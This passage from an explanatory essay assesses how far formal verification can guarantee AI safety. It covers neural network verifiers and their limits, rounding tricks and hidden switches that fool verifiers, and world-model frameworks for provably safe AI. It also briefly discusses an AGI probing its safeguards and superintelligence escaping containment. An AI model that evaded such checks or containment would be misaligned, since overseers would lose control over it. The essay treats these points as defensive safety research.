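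Two months later, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) raised the count to sixteen vulnerabilities across six projects. The causes it lists include false proofs, unsound axioms, wrong specifications and unverified code. An axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof, so a single false one can make a proof worthless. Symbolic Software is Kobeissi's firm and has a public quarrel with Cryspen, so an independent review would carry more weight than either company's account. If Symbolic Software is right, people relied on some proofs that established nothing, even though the checker may have worked as designed.

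| Where the fault lay | Cases |
|---|---|
| Proved code | None reported in seL4, CompCert's optimising stages, the distributed protocols or lean-zip; disputed for libcrux |
| Specification or model | IronFleet's repeated requests; a faulty check in a Chapar test program; CompCert's PowerPC model; the WPA2 handshake; wrong specifications alleged in Cryspen's projects |
| Tools | Three bugs in IronFleet's tools; Lean's runtime, compiled code and proof checker; seL4's assumptions about compilers; unsound axioms alleged in Cryspen's projects |
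| Hardware | Spectre; small defects in seL4's hardware assumptions |
| Unproved code | CompCert's front end; ten shim bugs in Verdi and Chapar; lean-zip's archive reader; seL4's start-up code and unverified versions; nine bugs in Cryspen's libraries |
| Use outside the assumptions | Verdi's crash when a server fell too far behind |

The table supports those who trust proofs, since researchers have found hardly any code that violates a validly proved property within the model. It also supports Yampolskiy's claim that some error always remains, since every one of these systems had a defect outside its proof. Researchers tend to write about systems in which they found something, which exaggerates the pattern. Even so, the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw used in the earlier risk calculation looks far too optimistic for the complete safety argument of a newly verified system. Most of the defects were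 minor, and developers could repair them afterwards, but a permanent certificate would have to be justified without assuming that repairs will be possible.

### From fifteen years to for ever

If the proof is ignored, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a single machine that has run for fifteen years without a failure about a 13 per cent chance of running for another century without one. Many machines together provide much stronger evidence. If 10,000 machines had each run the same software for fifteen years without a failure, the chance that a particular one would last another century would be over 99.9 per cent, though its chance of lasting for ever would still be zero.

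These figures are only a guide to the future if conditions stay similar, and the worst failures in the table happened when somebody tried something new. WPA2 was 13 years old when Vanhoef and Piessens published their attack, and mainstream processors had used speculative execution since the 1990s. Both would have had a clean record for these flaws until shortly before the discovery. seL4's good record over fifteen years is therefore weak evidence about assumptions that nobody has yet thought to attack. An AGI trying to get around its safeguards might test such assumptions much harder than human attackers have.

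The programs behind this record are also small. The proof work specific to seL4 took 11 person-years for a kernel of 8,700 lines of C. At that rate, a million lines would take nearly 1,300 person-years. The actual effort could be higher, because a new feature can disturb invariants throughout a program. In 2017 Fisher and colleagues put the limit for the most demanding kinds of proof at around 100,000 lines of code. AI systems that write proofs are changing this quickly. Trail of Bits mentions a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from Anthropic that runs to 13 million lines. Even if proofs take less work, someone still has to decide what to prove. Fisher and colleagues note that one can state concisely what makes a compiler correct, while even a small kernel needs a long specification.

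HACMS avoided the problem of size by verifying only the parts that restricted the rest of the system. Engineers did not have to verify the quadcopter's Linux system, which was far larger than seL4. This is the best evidence so far that a small verified component can contain a large, hostile one. This evidence applies where engineers can define the forbidden outcome as something the small component can check, such as a position on a map or access to a block of memory.

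The record offers much less support for a guarantee about the large component itself. To make seL4 easier to verify, Klein and colleagues kept it to one processor, ran it with interrupts mostly switched off and avoided features of C that make reasoning difficult. Fisher and colleagues advise against trying to verify existing software, because its developers will not have made such choices. Today's AI systems are even harder to verify, since most of what they do depends on billions of numbers set by training rather than written by programmers.

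## Experiments in proving properties of neural networks

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total. One common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights, also called parameters, until the network does well on a set of examples.

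Engineers who verify a kernel can read its code and ask the programmers what each part is for. A trained network consists of weights that nobody chose, and no single weight stands for "aircraft ahead". In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) considered it impossible to reason about a large network by hand.

Most networks also have no specification. Developers train a network to recognise pedestrians because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Researchers therefore verify networks mostly against substitutes, such as a rule covering part of the desired behaviour or a requirement that small changes to an input do not change the answer.

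### Bounds and cases

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLU neurons and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Suppose the specification requires that y never exceed 1.5. The simplest way to try to prove this is to start from the range of the input and compute the range of possible values at each step of the network. Since x is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are each between 0 and 1, so their sum is between 0 and 2. These interval bounds are correct but too loose to prove the specification, because they treat the two neurons as independent when no value of x makes both equal to 1.

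Splitting the problem at x = 0 solves it:

- If x is between 0 and 1, then ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x is between −1 and 0, then ReLU(x) = 0 and ReLU(−x) = −x, so y = −x, which is again at most 1.

The true maximum is 1, so the specification holds. Once a verifier has fixed whether each neuron is on or off, a ReLU network is a linear formula, which is easy to analyse. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations, or up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

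Tighter bounds reduce the number of cases to check. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These linear bounds add up to 1 because the x's cancel, so they prove the specification without any splitting. Linear bounds still get looser with each layer of a deep network, so the best current tools compute them first and split only where they are too loose to decide whether the specification holds.

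### Collision avoidance in 2017

Katz and colleagues applied case splitting to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that warns drones of collisions. It uses the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft to advise the drone to carry on or to turn left or right, weakly or strongly. An earlier version looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. Engineers wanted to replace the table with 45 networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLU neurons, that together took up less than three megabytes. Earlier certification work had simulated 1.5 million encounters, but this couldn't rule out bad advice in encounters that weren't simulated.

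Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, extends a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets some neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron into cases only if it keeps needing repair. After Reluplex had split about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

They checked ten properties, with mixed results:

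- When the other aircraft is directly ahead, the networks never advise that the way is clear. Reluplex proved two versions of this for 42 networks each, which took about eight hours and three and a half hours in total.
- When the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear" stays on the right side of a threshold. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in about four and a half days, using 1.5 million splits, and ran out of time on the other four.
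- When the vertical separation is large, one network never advises a strong turn. Reluplex ran out of time.
- When the vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, another network either repeats that advice or reports that the way is clear. This was false. Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the table, and Katz and colleagues planned to have the network retrained.

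This case was unusually well suited to verification because engineers could compare the networks with the table. Even so, the proofs cover only the advice the networks give. Proving that aircraft following the advice would avoid each other also requires a model of how aircraft move, and Katz and colleagues left that proof to later work.

They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which places it among a large group of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "a or b or c", where each letter is 1 for true or 0 for false, and the task is to find values that make every clause true. For one clause, the formula

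1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 if at least one letter is 1, and 0 otherwise. For "not c", the network uses 1 − c. A network that adds up n such formulas can output n only if some choice of values makes all n clauses true. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

Like the other worst-case theorems, this one does not rule out easy cases. Reluplex needed 1.5 million splits for 41 networks, even though each network had 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of active and inactive neurons.

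### What the tools could prove by 2026

Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 teams entered 13 tools the following year. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splitting on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Two researchers built the runner-up in two months, mostly by instructing Anthropic's Claude.

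Three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and many problems took a few seconds. The table gives the best results on some of the other networks.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Time limit per problem | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple controllers | 1,000–4,000 | The system never leaves a safe region | About 90 seconds | 6 proofs and 6 counterexamples in 12 problems |
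| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class for similar sentences | 20 seconds | 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples in 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Suitable advice in a range of encounters | 116 seconds | 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples in 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after tiny changes to an image | 100 seconds | 123 proofs in 200, by α,β-CROWN |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Same label after small changes to an image | 100 seconds | 139 proofs and 39 counterexamples in 200 |
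| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to one or more pixels | 20 minutes on average | 18 proofs in 18 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. Such a small change leaves most neurons fixed on or off, so the verifier has few neurons to split into separate cases. The ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of distance, angle and speed, in which many neurons can switch. The competition added VGG16 in 2022 and still had no larger network in 2026.

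Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify. The two in the competition have only two or three layers and label about 60 per cent of images correctly. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the problems on these transformers, against 123 for α,β-CROWN. However, a tool that declared every problem safe might also have scored 200, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these problems, had already removed most images for which it could find a counterexample. ACT also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other problems.

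Results on language are even more limited. The sentence classifiers in the competition recognise either medical queries or questions about whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then checks a box, meaning a range for each number, that contains the lists for a sentence and various rewordings of it. It found a counterexample in 61 per cent of the boxes, though a counterexample need not correspond to any real sentence. The proof does not cover the language model, and a new rewording could fall outside the box.

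*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether a whole language model, GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, still chooses the same next word after tiny changes to the numbers that represent its input. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 40 per cent of 50 samples. It multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor of 2, because a factor of 1.5 had allowed some wrong verdicts. With a factor of 2, tests found no wrong verdicts on GPT-2 or a smaller model. But a safety factor chosen by testing doesn't provide the same assurance as a proof, and GPT-2 dates from 2019.

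### What local robustness leaves out

Most of these image and language results concern local robustness. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. For an image, δ limits how much the brightness of each pixel can change. For the vision transformers, the limit was 1/255, which is one step on the usual brightness scale.

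A proof of local robustness guarantees protection against one kind of attack, in which somebody alters an image too slightly for people to notice but enough to fool the network. The proof covers every such alteration, including those that nobody has thought of. Because the network is fixed, the proof also holds no matter how many times the network is used.

However, robustness doesn't require the label to be right. A network that labels every image a cat is perfectly robust. A network that mistakes an image of a stop sign for a speed limit sign can be provably robust at that image, which means it makes the same mistake on all the nearby images.

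The guarantee also covers only inputs within the neighbourhood. Moving a camera slightly can change many pixels by far more than one step. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark that models camera movement directly, and the best tools solved 99 of its 100 problems. But its examples of permitted movement are 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees. A robot crossing a room would move beyond the range covered by such a proof almost at once.

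Larger neighbourhoods take much longer to verify. Reluplex took six seconds to prove an ACAS Xu network robust at one input for δ = 0.01, and about four hours for δ = 0.1. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove global robustness, which applies to all inputs, by comparing two copies of a network. This doubled the number of neurons, and they succeeded only on small networks.

Developers can train networks to be more robust, but this may reduce accuracy. On a standard set of small photographs, one network in the 2026 competition trained for changes of up to 2/255 labelled 84 per cent of images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify both correctness and robustness for 66 per cent. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent.

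The safety certificates in the first row of the table come closer to a permanent guarantee. The tools examine a network that combines a controller with a model of the system it controls. They try to prove that a set of safe states is an invariant, as in the water tank example but with a neural network in place of the hand-written rule. Such a proof covers unlimited time and every state in the modelled region. But the systems have only two to six state variables, and the proofs assume that the model of their behaviour is correct.

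### When rounding breaks a proof

Many verifiers treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round. In a common 32-bit format, numbers have about seven significant digits, so 100,000,000 + 1 comes out as 100,000,000. The sum

100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000

is therefore 0 if the computer works from left to right, and 1 if it does the subtraction first. Suppose that a network switches to dangerous behaviour whenever this sum is above 0.5. It would be safe on one chip and dangerous on another that adds in a different order.

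Researchers have used rounding to defeat real verifiers. In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard took image classifiers that a supposedly exact verifier had declared robust around certain images, and found images within the permitted distance that the classifiers labelled differently. The same year, Dániel Zombori and colleagues showed that a network could contain a hidden switch, much like the one above, that such a verifier would miss.

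Reluplex had the same weakness. Exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic and had the program measure its accumulated error after every 5,000 steps of a certain kind. If the error was above one in a million, the program rebuilt its equations from the original ones. They wrote that this increased confidence in the results but didn't guarantee soundness.

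The organisers of VNN-COMP also changed their rules in 2026 because of rounding. In earlier rounds, they had accepted counterexamples that satisfied the specification only to within a small tolerance. In principle, one tool could then correctly prove a property while another "refuted" it with a counterexample that the rules allowed. Under the new rules, a counterexample overturns a proof only if it satisfies the original specification with no tolerance when the organisers run the network with fixed software. Ladner and colleagues concede that this run also involves rounding, so its results may differ from those of exact arithmetic.

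A verifier can account for rounding by widening its bounds at every step to cover the largest possible error. One of the competition tools, PyRAT, does this on ordinary processors, though not necessarily on the faster graphics processors. If a proof leaves a wide enough margin, it remains valid whatever order the chip performs the operations in. Rounding is therefore a solvable problem, unlike the lack of a specification, but widening the bounds slows verification and makes some proofs fail for lack of margin.

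Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. In 2026, eight of the competition's 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the tool with the most gave 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. The competition doesn't yet require tools to support a claim of safety with a proof that a small checker can examine, so relying on such a claim means trusting the whole verifier. The organisers hope to require these proofs eventually.

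### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

General-purpose verifiers don't use any information about what a network has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that information by working backwards from the weights to an algorithm that people can follow. This information could make proofs much shorter.

Suppose a network has 300 inputs between −1 and 1, passes each one through a pair of neurons like those in the small example, and adds up the results. Splitting on the sign of every input would produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. But someone who notices that each pair removes any minus sign from its input needs only two cases to prove that a pair never outputs more than 1, and therefore that the total never exceeds 300.

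In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower limits on the accuracy of small transformers trained to pick out the largest of a few numbers. They devised 102 proof strategies and tested them on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the model worked, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter limits.

The main obstacle in these experiments was noise. A trained network follows its algorithm only approximately, and the small deviations have no pattern that a short proof could use, so the proof must allow for the worst case of each one. These allowances build up as the calculation proceeds, and the accuracy the proof guarantees may end up far below the model's real accuracy. Larger models have more layers over which this buildup can occur.

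The approach has one great advantage over using interpretability to inspect a network informally. An inspector who misunderstands the network may be falsely reassured. The same misunderstanding would make a proof fail or give a weak bound, but whatever the proof establishes is still true.

### Turning the network into code

In 2023, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed a way to avoid verifying neural networks at all. Developers would train a network only to discover an algorithm. AI tools would then extract the algorithm as ordinary code and prove that the code meets a specification. The developers would run this code instead of the network.

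Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues tested the extraction step in 2024 with a program called MIPS. They began with 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers, that a small recurrent network (one that reads its input a step at a time and keeps a running memory) can learn. MIPS works in three stages:

1. It looks for whole numbers that capture everything the network keeps in its memory.
2. It uses them to describe the network as a machine that moves between a limited number of states.
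3. It searches for a short formula that reproduces the moves, and writes it out in Python.

MIPS solved 32 of the tasks. GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when asked to write the programs directly. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 could not.

A faulty extraction wouldn't undermine safety, because the proof would be about the code that runs. At worst the code would perform less well than the network. A more serious problem is that short code may not exist for most of what large networks do. Binary addition has a compact rule that people already knew, but recognising a face or holding a conversation may depend on millions of small regularities, and a faithful translation into code might be as long and unreadable as the weights.

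Tegmark's side can reply that people wouldn't have to read or understand the code, because an AI system could write both the code and its proof, and a simple checker could confirm the proof. The proof would still need a specification, though, and none of the 62 tasks tests whether anyone can write one for a conversation. Some developers are pursuing a more modest version of this approach, in which large AI systems produce small networks or programs designed for verification from the start.

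### The distance to frontier models

The largest network in the 2026 competition, VGG16, has 138 million parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, and Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the competition's vision transformers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their latest models.

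Verification tools have improved quickly. Before Reluplex, specialised tools could handle only networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons, and ACAS Xu proofs that once took hours or days now take seconds or minutes. If size were the only obstacle, a 7,000-fold gap might not look hopeless.

But the gap in what the proofs cover is much wider. The VGG16 proofs concern 18 small neighbourhoods, and the GPT-2 result concerns tiny changes to the representation of 50 inputs. A safety guarantee for a language model would have to hold for every prompt anyone might type. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 words and word fragments, so there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten pieces. A proof would have to cover nearly all of them together, as an invariant does. Someone would first have to state precisely which answers are unsafe.

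## What a safety proof would have to assume about the world

Whether an AI system's answer is unsafe usually depends on what happens afterward. The same page of chemistry can help a student or a poisoner. Proving that a number never goes above 100 doesn't require considering such consequences, but proving that an AI system will never hurt anyone requires a description, called a world model, of the people and things its outputs affect. The most ambitious proposals for provably safe AI rely on a world model, and critics doubt that anyone could write one or that it would stay accurate.

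### The argument that proof is the only path

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes one of the boldest arguments for provable safety. It claims that provable safety will soon be technically feasible and is the only way to guarantee control of an AGI.

The first claim assumes that AI systems write both the code and the proofs, while people control the specification and the proof checker. No matter how intelligent such a system became, it could not prove a falsehood or do something provably impossible.

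In Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, chips would run only programs that had a valid proof, and secure devices called provable contracts would check each physical action against a specification before allowing it. Their example is a terrorist group that uses an AGI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. The design program, the data centre's chips, the laboratory's DNA synthesiser and the drones would each need a proof of safety to work.

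Tegmark and Omohundro base their second claim on Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from his incompleteness theorems. It states that anything true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states, so Tegmark and Omohundro infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AGI might find.

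This inference holds for a closed, finite machine whose rules and starting state are fully known. In principle, someone could run the machine until it returned to an earlier state, and the record of the run would be a proof. But the inference fails if the axioms leave something out. If they describe the water tank's controller but not its starting level, nobody can prove that the level never exceeds 95, because a tank that starts at 99 also fits the axioms. The real tank started at 50 and is safe. A missing proof may therefore reflect a lack of knowledge rather than a weakness that an attacker could use.

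Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that a clever adversary can fake evidence of safety but not a proof. This is a better argument, though an adversary can still fake evidence that a proof's assumptions hold. They acknowledge that someone could hack a camera and alter its pictures, and they list trustworthy sensors among the unsolved problems.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a broader framework. The 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Sanjit Seshia, whose doubts about verifying AI Yampolskiy quotes. A guaranteed safe AI system, in their sense, comes with a quantitative guarantee that depends on three components:

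- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier provides a certificate that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

The guarantee can set an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than rule out harm entirely. The AI system can also remain a black box, as long as the verifier approves each output before it takes effect.

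Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the levels.

| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models verified against the laws of physics; 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
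| Specification (0–7) | 1: human judges use their intuition | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 4: logical rules that use neural networks to recognise some concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 9: a sound upper limit on the chance of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

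Dalrymple and colleagues consider a verifier strong enough only at Level 8 or above. On the other two scales, for the world model and the specification, a higher level on one makes a high level on the other harder to reach. The motor's speed limit would probably count as Level 5 for the world model, since the proof covers only the machine, but only Level 3 for the specification. A specification that covers harm to people needs a world model, and the more kinds of harm it covers, the more the model has to include. Dalrymple and colleagues would mix levels within one system, using rigorous models of its sensors and weaker models of society.

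### A DNA synthesiser that makes nothing harmful

A DNA synthesiser builds strands of DNA from a sequence of letters that the user enters. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that checks each sequence before the machine makes it. The system would have to verify that the risk of harmful uses stays below a conservative limit. Written out, the requirement is that for every sequence s that the machine makes,

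P(serious harm, given that the machine makes s) ≤ ε,

where ε is the highest acceptable probability.

The specification has to define serious harm. It must state how bad an injury must be to count and over what period, and whether to reject a vaccine that makes a few people ill but saves thousands. It also has to state whether harm counts if the buyer could have caused it without the machine.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe the world model in one line as the relationship between molecular structures and disease. A full version would have to connect a genetic sequence to the molecules it encodes, those molecules to their effects in a cell, and those effects to illness. It would also have to cover how an infection spreads, how doctors respond and what buyers do with their orders.

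Even a perfect model would need initial data, including the condition of people's cells, the population's immunity and what other materials a buyer has. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells.

Less ambitious safety requirements are much easier to write down. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Another possibility is a provable contract that checks for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The machine would then make only sequences that a safety authority had signed.

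| | Makes nothing harmful | Makes nothing on a list of pathogens | Makes nothing without a signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | A definition of harm and a maximum probability | The list, and a rule for what counts as a match | A valid signature for every sequence |
| World model | Biology, medicine and the behaviour of buyers | The machine | The machine, and the difficulty of forging signatures |
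| Initial data | The state of human bodies and what buyers already have | The machine as built, and the stored list | The machine as built, and the authority's key |
| Left to human judgement | What counts as harm, and how much risk to accept | Which pathogens to list | Whether each sequence is safe |

There are about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of 200 letters, and a proof about the list or the signature would cover them all without using any biology. Engineers have already completed similar proofs for seL4 and the HACMS quadcopter. But the theorem about the list would still be true if the machine made a dangerous virus that nobody had listed.

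### Physics, biology and missing data

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used library for testing programs, said that a full safety proof would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He pointed out that biologists have yet to identify much of the genetic material in the human body, and that a proof would also need quantum chemistry.

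Current simulations are far from such a model. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, which has about two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex, and a virus may take years to do all its damage.

The data are just as far out of reach. In 2024, Google researchers published a 1.4-petabyte map of about a millionth of a human brain. At that rate, a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes. That would map one person's brain at one moment, but a dangerous sequence could affect anyone.

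Engineers don't have proofs of this kind for simpler machines either. The ACAS Xu proofs cover only the networks' advice. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely.

AI could help to find proofs, but building a model of the world and collecting the data for it is harder. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise that an AI system may have to reach AGI before it can turn all its knowledge into code that people can verify. Some researchers think that would be too late.

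Even with a complete proof, a buyer would have to know that the synthesiser in the laboratory matches the one in the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which someone hides a tiny component in a chip, and a rare instruction gradually charges it until it lets the attacker in. They propose tamper sensors, secure factories and hardware that is easy to inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues expect certificates to help rival countries or companies cooperate, because checking one requires little trust. Somebody would still have to inspect the machine to confirm that it matches the proof.

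Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that with a world model, developers only swap the problem of showing directly that the AI system is safe for the problem of showing that the model matches reality. He would prefer them to spend the time working out what could go wrong and why.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that writing them down in a world model at least lets other people challenge them. Moving the problem from the AI to the world model also helps if the model is simpler than the AI. They point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. But the outside world has no such short set of rules, so the benefit depends on how much of the world the specification involves.

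They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. But such a system needs to predict only one route to its goal, so its world model could be too incomplete for a safety proof, which has to rule out every route to disaster.

### Bounds instead of simulations

Dalrymple, who until recently ran a research programme based on these ideas at the British agency ARIA, answered some of the doubts in *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He said a world model doesn't have to be a simulator. Nobody can predict the weather 15 years ahead, but a model might still support a proof that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1 per cent.

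A weight on a spring illustrates the idea. Let m be its mass, v its speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance of the weight from its resting point. Its energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx².

Without friction this total stays the same, and friction can only reduce it. Since ½mv² is never negative, ½kx² is at most E, so x is at most √(2E/k). If k is 200 newtons per metre and the starting energy is at most 1 joule, the weight will never be more than 10 centimetres from its resting point.

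Like the water tank's invariant, this proof covers unlimited time without a simulation. It also needs little data, since an upper limit on the starting energy is enough. Dalrymple mentioned energy arguments as one way to get such guarantees for physical systems. These arguments answer part of the objection about simulation and missing data, but this proof assumes that nobody pushes the weight.

Dalrymple also argued that science already has roughly the right models at the scale of a power grid or a supply chain. Physicists have tested their theories at energies and distances many orders of magnitude beyond anything that affects infrastructure. Critics can reply that knowing the basic laws is not enough to derive how water freezes under pressure or how concrete cracks. Engineers rely on measurements, approximations that work only in particular settings, and large safety margins. Dalrymple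 accepts that many scientific models are not yet in a form that computers can use. He thinks auditing them all could take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, with help from AI.

On biology he has moved much closer to the critics. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he would verify that a highly automated factory makes only protective equipment, such as masks, rather than try to verify that a particular genetic code is not a virus. The equipment would help people survive an outbreak whatever caused it. This specification is about what the factory makes, so it doesn't require a model of the human body.

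Such narrow guarantees leave out much of what people want from AI. Dalrymple estimates that tasks with a precise specification and only one correct answer generate 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but he doubts that such software can compete with machine learning where machine learning is strongest. He adds that people can easily turn a safe tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. A certificate for the tool wouldn't cover what that agent does.

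### How a proof can allow for ignorance

A world model that gave an exact value for everything would almost certainly be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the model to represent both Bayesian uncertainty, where people can put probabilities on the possibilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where they can't.

Without probabilities, the model can contain a set of possibilities, and the verifier has to prove the specification for all of them. Suppose we know only that the tank's inlet adds between 0 and 8 units of water each minute. The original controller adds water at any level up to 90, so the level could reach 98. If the controller adds water only up to 87, the level can't go above 87 + 8 = 95, however irregular the inlet is. But because the controller always has to allow for the largest inflow, the tank is often emptier than it needs to be.

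Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the same way, by allowing each person a range of behaviour and requiring the proof to hold for anything in that range. This works for a self-driving car because there is a limit to how fast a pedestrian can move. It works much less well for a chatbot, because the range would include people who find harmful uses for harmless advice, and a system that had to be safe with all of them might be unable to say anything.

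Where people can assign probabilities, they can take either an average or an upper limit, and the choice matters. Suppose experts are considering three models of the same risk:

- The first has a 90 per cent probability of being right and gives a one in a million chance of harm.
- The second has a 9 per cent probability and gives a 1 in 10,000 chance.
- The third has a 1 per cent probability and gives a 1 in 10 chance.

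The average chance of harm is 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.09 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01 × 10⁻¹, or about 1 in 1,000. The upper limit is 1 in 10. If the highest acceptable risk is 1 in 100, the system passes if judged by the average but fails if judged by the upper limit. Nearly all of the average comes from the model the experts think least likely, much as the possible flaw dominated the calculation by Ord and colleagues. Neither figure allows for a fourth model that nobody has thought of.

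Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula that accounts for errors in the model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it for n steps in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000 a day, this lower bound is 96 per cent over a year but less than 3 per cent over a century, and it approaches zero over unlimited time. The actual probability may be much higher, because an error in the model doesn't always lead to harm, but the proof doesn't establish that.

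### Which assumptions go out of date

A valid safety proof about an unchanged program stays valid, but it would have to rely on people's current understanding of physics, which can change even though the laws themselves don't. Yampolskiy's paper *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that the relevance of a proof "might go out the window when physics next gets revised".

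Past revisions of physics have been less disruptive than that. Einstein's theories replaced Newton's but hardly changed the calculations for a bridge. As a further precaution, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the specification forbid the system from creating conditions in which current theories might fail. Dalrymple, a leading advocate of this approach, gave The Cognitive Revolution an estimate well short of indefinite safety. People could build containers that a superintelligence could not escape for at least another 20 or 30 years, Dalrymple said, after which new physics might become a concern.

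Other assumptions can fail much sooner. Even the proof for the synthesiser that requires signatures, which assumes very little about the world, relies on signatures that are secure only while certain mathematical problems take too long to solve. A new algorithm or type of computer could change that. Someone might also invent a way to make DNA without a synthesiser, which the theorem doesn't cover.

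Sensors that detect every known form of tampering may miss new ones as attackers improve. Tegmark and Omohundro treat the abilities of current AI systems as the minimum that future attackers will have.

The authority that signs the sequences could lose its budget, its independence or its best scientists. Tegmark and Omohundro worry about companies gaining control of their regulators, and write that no technical safety work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence takes control of its national government.

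The meaning of harm also changes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people already disagree about borderline cases. A definition fixed in 1926 might well have allowed asbestos and leaded petrol.

AI could make all of this happen faster. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them, so that earlier safety figures no longer apply. They think developers should assume that powerful AI will create situations nobody has seen before.

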